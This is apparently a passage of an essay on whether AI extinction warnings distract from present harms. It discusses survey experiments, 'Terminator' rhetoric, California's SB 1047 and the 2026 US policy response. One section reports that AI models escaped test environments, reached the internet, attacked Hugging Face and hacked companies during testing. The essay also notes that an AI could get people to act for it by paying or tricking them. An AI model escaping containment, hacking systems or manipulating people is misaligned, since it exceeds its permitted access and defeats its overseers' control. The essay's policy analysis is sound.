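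In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the charge on 10,800 people. They ran three survey experiments in 2024 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, and nobody took part twice.

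In each experiment, Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups read five headlines, each with a few lines of text. One group read about AI as a threat to human existence, another about its present harms, and the third about its benefits. The fourth, a control group, saw no headlines. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in tone.

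In the first experiment, people rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. Hoes and Gilardi realised this question might mix up how likely a harm was with how bad it would be, so they later asked about likelihood (over the next ten years) and impact separately. The table compares people who read the existential headlines with the control group.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted P |
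|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harms | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harms | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harms | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
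| AI's capability to cause present harms | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of present harms | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

P is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if all 69 were false, three or four would pass the usual 5% standard by chance, so Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the figures to allow for this.

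The headlines made existential harm seem more plausible, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about present harms also rose slightly in six of the seven comparisons, though usually by too little to rule out chance. People in every group thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of present harms, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after adjustment. The third experiment didn't reproduce it. Judging by the P value, that experiment's results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. Averaging the two results gives a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, so if reading about extinction makes present harms seem less serious, the effect is probably very small.

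### Legislators' limited time

Hoes and Gilardi measured worry, and people can worry more about one harm without worrying less about another. A legislature's time is limited, so a committee that spends its only free afternoon on extinction can't also spend it on fraud. The study participants weren't legislators and read only five headlines, so the experiments can't show how years of coverage affect a parliament's agenda. Hoes described the result carefully in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

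The research review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulatory attention as open questions. It describes an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI make documented social and environmental harms less visible.

Some institutions have narrowed their attention in roughly the way critics describe. The International AI Safety Report dropped bias, privacy and copyright from its 2026 edition. In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. But these changes are weak evidence that concern about extinction displaced concern about bias. The renamed institute also took on more work on crime, which is a present harm. The renaming came days after US Vice President JD Vance criticised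 AI regulation in Paris, so the British government may have wanted to stay aligned with the US government.

Researchers could test crowding out by counting the hours that committees spend on each kind of harm before and after a burst of alarm about extinction. If the hours on fraud and discrimination fell while the total stayed the same, that would be good evidence of crowding out. Nobody seems to have published such a count.

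Some stories may even lead people to consider a wider range of harms. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) sorted the harms that participants named into 17 types. In the control group, three types (worse health, lost services or benefits, and breaches of privacy) made up 79% of the answers. People who had read a story named a wider range of harms, and people who had also discussed it named the widest range.

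The researchers measured this range with Shannon entropy, H = −Σ *p* log<sub>2</sub> *p*, where *p* is the share of answers of each type. 2<sup>H</sup> is the number of equally common types that would have the same entropy. This comes to about five for the control group, between seven and eight for the story alone, and 13 for the story with discussion. But these stories were about health care, and people may well learn less about lost benefits from a story in which everyone dies.

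Some campaigners worry that warnings of extinction don't move people at all, and so don't crowd out other concerns. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that such warnings have not produced sustained public mobilisation. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't relate extinction to their own lives.

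### "Science fiction" as an argument

Officials have compared AI to films for years, and not always to dismiss the danger. In 2016, General Paul Selva, then the second most senior American military officer, called the problem of weapons that choose their own targets the "Terminator conundrum". He later told senators that robots shouldn't decide whether to kill people. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat who wants binding rules, opened a hearing in May 2023 by saying that advances in AI were no longer "fantasies of science fiction".

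Other people use the comparison to argue against taking action. In *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (The Patriot Post, September 2026), the conservative columnist Rich Lowry wrote that we aren't living in the plot of *The Terminator* and shouldn't scare ourselves into giving up a transformative technology. He doubted that anyone could enforce a deal with China to slow down, which is a serious difficulty. He also argued that people are unlikely to give AI control of nuclear weapons because they have seen how the film ends. He thus credited the film with teaching decision makers something useful, as defenders of science fiction do.

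The film may also have misled Lowry about what an AI without a body could do. He couldn't see how a hostile superintelligence would kill everyone without launching missiles, building robots or releasing a virus, and he thought people could presumably unplug an AI that had no body. But an AI system can get people to act for it by paying or tricking them, and it may be running on many computers. He did accept that criminals could use AI to attack banks and infrastructure, and that dangerous laboratories would need protection.

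A danger's resemblance to a film is poor evidence of whether the danger is real, since studios choose plots for commercial reasons. Pointing to the film is a fair reply only to someone whose fear is based solely on it.

The comparison may not work as ridicule, either. When Young and Carpenter reminded people of killer-robot films, opposition to autonomous weapons didn't fall significantly. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* criticizes a 2023 headline in which evil AI robots rise up "like the Terminator", and notes that strict AI bills followed soon after. The headline may not have caused the bills, but it evidently didn't make legislators too embarrassed to take up the subject.

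### California's SB 1047

Both charges came up in California in 2024 over SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut a model down completely. The state could have sued them over mass deaths or damage of at least $500 million, for example from a biological weapon or a cyberattack. These provisions did not depend on a machine becoming conscious or having a body.

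Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and investor, told the Financial Times that the bill would create massive liabilities for "science-fiction risks". Representative Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, complained to Wiener about distraction. She wrote that the bill was skewed towards hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored demonstrable ones such as misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes. (More than 125 people from film and television, including J. J. Abrams and Mark Hamill, signed a letter supporting the bill, which can't have made it sound less like a film.)

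Despite the ridicule, the state senate passed an early version of the bill by 32 votes to 1, and both houses passed the final version in August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, but he agreed with Wiener in his veto message that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, regardless of how people used them, and could give the public a false sense of security.

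In California, concern about present harms may have crowded out concern about catastrophe. Shortly before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom told a conference that he had to weigh demonstrable risks against hypothetical ones and couldn't solve for everything. He signed 17 other bills on generative AI within about 30 days, on subjects such as deepfakes and watermarks. This is only one state in one year, and technology companies lobbied hard against SB 1047, so Newsom might have vetoed it even without competing concerns. Still, the case is some evidence against the idea that legislators who debate extinction will neglect everything else.

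### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's experimental models broke out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and coordinated the attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. Anthropic's four cases became public between late July and early September. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests (CNN, "An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing", August 2026; The Indian Express, "Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI", September 2026).

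None of these models had or needed a body. Many members of Congress rarely or never use AI, but they didn't have to understand how training works to see that one company's software had broken into another company. So the incidents should have stopped anyone from dismissing the danger only because it sounded like a film.

Some legislators reacted quickly. On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a "kill switch" bill. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a response to the attack. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the bill would require developers to be able to shut their models down and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so in certain emergencies.

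The wider alarm began in September, after warnings from people inside the industry. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, quit on 8 September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Four days later Amodei called for a slower pace. eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026), an AFP report, describes how Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer then demanded a classified briefing for all senators. House Republican Anna Paulina Luna wanted a special session on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a ban on superintelligence.

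### Hawley and Blumenthal's bill

On 15 September, Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley asked congressional leaders for a vote on a bill they had introduced a year earlier. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes their letter, in which the senators wrote that hacks by "rogue AI agent swarms" had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do. The hacks can't have inspired the bill, which came first, but they gave its sponsors a much better argument for it.

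The bill would set up a programme at the Department of Energy to test advanced AI and assess the risk of "adverse AI incidents". According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), these could include loss of control and a foreign adversary using a system as a weapon, but also serious damage to civil liberties, competition or the job market. Legislators who fear different harms can therefore support the same bill, which suggests that stories of catastrophe do not simply crowd out other concerns.

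A hearing that Hawley chaired on 30 September was similar. Its subject was attacks by AI agents, but Senator Ashley Moody asked about fraud and harm to children. Two other Republicans, Rick Scott and Joni Ernst, stressed the need to keep up with China. At this hearing, at least, rivalry with China competed with AI safety for attention more obviously than extinction did with fraud.

Hawley described AI agents as products, whose makers should pay if a recklessly designed one crashes a hospital's emergency room. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy introduced a separate bill to make both developers and operators liable for hacking, under criminal as well as civil law. This approach focuses on the people behind the machine, whom critics say science fiction hides. Paul Ohm, a law professor, told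 the hearing that existing hacking laws can be hard to apply because prosecutors may have to prove intent, a standard that legislators wrote with people in mind. These laws can therefore make the same mistake as the films by focusing on malice.

Congress had little time for any of this. When the House returned on 14 September, it had four working days before members went home to campaign for the midterm elections. Mike Johnson, the Speaker, said that an emergency session to regulate AI would make the United States lose the race with China. Responsibility for AI was also split among committees that rarely work together.

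Senators from both parties had been making progress on another safety bill, which was expected as early as the following week (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). But by 16 September the chance to act before the election had almost gone, according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the negotiations had stalled. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

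### From "hoax" to "guardrails"

President Trump's statements that autumn seem to move unevenly from ridicule to cautious acceptance. On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay, he told reporters in Ireland that "we can put guardrails", but complained that "negative forces" were raising things that wouldn't happen. *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026) also quotes him as saying that whoever wins with AI wins.

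The next day the president published six posts on social media against the warnings. RTL Today's *I am the hoax buster* (2026) quotes one in which he said he was breaking the hoax that AI would destroy the world and that "Robots will be marching into our Cities". Amodei had warned about a swarm of software agents taking over the internet, not about marching robots. This is the best recent example of what campaigners fear from Terminator pictures, because the president responded to the film's scenario instead of the essay's.

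Still, Trump probably didn't need the film to reject warnings about AI. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, points out that Trump put AI doom in the same class as climate change, the Russia investigation and his impeachments, none of which much resembles *The Terminator*. Basu attributes Trump's enthusiasm for AI to the race with China, the data centres, the booming stock market and the technology executives competing for his attention. All of these would have given him reasons to reject the warnings however researchers had phrased them.

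Trump's actions didn't entirely match his description of AI risks as a "hoax" either. In the same posts, he took credit for stopping Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reported that his administration had temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models. Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings* (2026) reported that on 21 September he again insisted that robots wouldn't attack people. Three days later, before talks with Chinese President Xi Jinping, he said he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

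On 29 September, Trump and Johnson met the heads of AI companies, who signed safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding". On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force would consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, among others. But The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reports that the force's stated purpose was to lead America's push for dominance in AI, and that Trump didn't say what powers it would have.

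The Republicans then lost ground in the midterm elections on 3 November. In a television interview broadcast five days later, Trump said he didn't "mind guardrails" as long as they didn't leave America far behind China. He was also open to working with Democrats on safeguards, according to *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). On 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders that AI was almost completely good but had "some bad elements", which governments had to manage very carefully. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reports that he said in the same speech that America opposed "any form of robust regulation".

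His tone had softened since September, but his policy had hardly changed. The companies' pledge was voluntary, and the task force had no known power to restrain them. The firmest new rule that autumn restricted Chinese access to American AI chips through data centres in other countries. It wouldn't have stopped an American model from breaking into Hugging Face.

### Films, incidents, insiders or voters

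No official seems to have credited a film with any of these decisions. Films may have supplied some of the language, such as "rogue" agents and marching robots, but both sides used it. Lieu told CNN that if people couldn't turn off a rogue AI, they might as well go to an island in the South Pacific and wait for the apocalypse. He had been working on keeping AI away from nuclear weapons since 2023, so his interest did not depend on a new film.

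The incidents are a more plausible cause of the attention in Congress. The kill switch bill came out in July, well before Coxon resigned, and Hawley and Blumenthal cited the hacks as their reason for urgency. But legislators can take up the subject without such incidents, as more than 100 British parliamentarians did when they signed ControlAI's statement on extinction before any of these break-ins. The incidents also weren't enough to cause general alarm in Washington, which took another seven weeks and the insiders' warnings.

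The warnings and the incidents are hard to separate, because Amodei gave the Hugging Face attack as one of his reasons for slowing down. Solender reports that several bipartisan efforts began in the week after the insiders spoke out, and that older bills got new attention. Legislators may have found the warnings convincing because they came from people who stood to lose money by slowing down. Trump doubted the warnings for the same reason, asking why an industry's leaders would call for rules that could bankrupt them.

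Pressure from voters is the most plausible explanation for Trump's softer words in November. Americans had increasingly turned against data centres, which became a major issue in the election. Xiao Qian, who studies AI governance at Tsinghua University in Beijing, noted in 凤凰网's *涉AI，特朗普最新表态* (2026), a report from the Chinese newspaper Global Times, that his remark about guardrails came after the vote and amid public calls for stronger regulation. But people can oppose a data centre because of their electricity bills without thinking about loss of control. Trump had also mentioned guardrails in September, before anyone had voted. Pressure from voters is also a weaker explanation for Hawley and Blumenthal, neither of whom was up for re-election in 2026.

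Trump may not have changed his mind. In November an interviewer asked him whether America should accept AI's risks to stay ahead of China, and "yes" would have been an unpopular answer. Eleven days later he was speaking to foreign leaders whose rules could affect American companies. He could have stressed a different part of the same view each time.

Published reports also can't show what Trump learned in private. ABC News reports that he met Altman in the week before the "hoax" posts, but not what they discussed. Kaplan could reconstruct Reagan's response to *WarGames* partly because, more than 30 years later, he had documents from the Reagan Library. Any equivalent papers from Trump's White House will stay closed for years.
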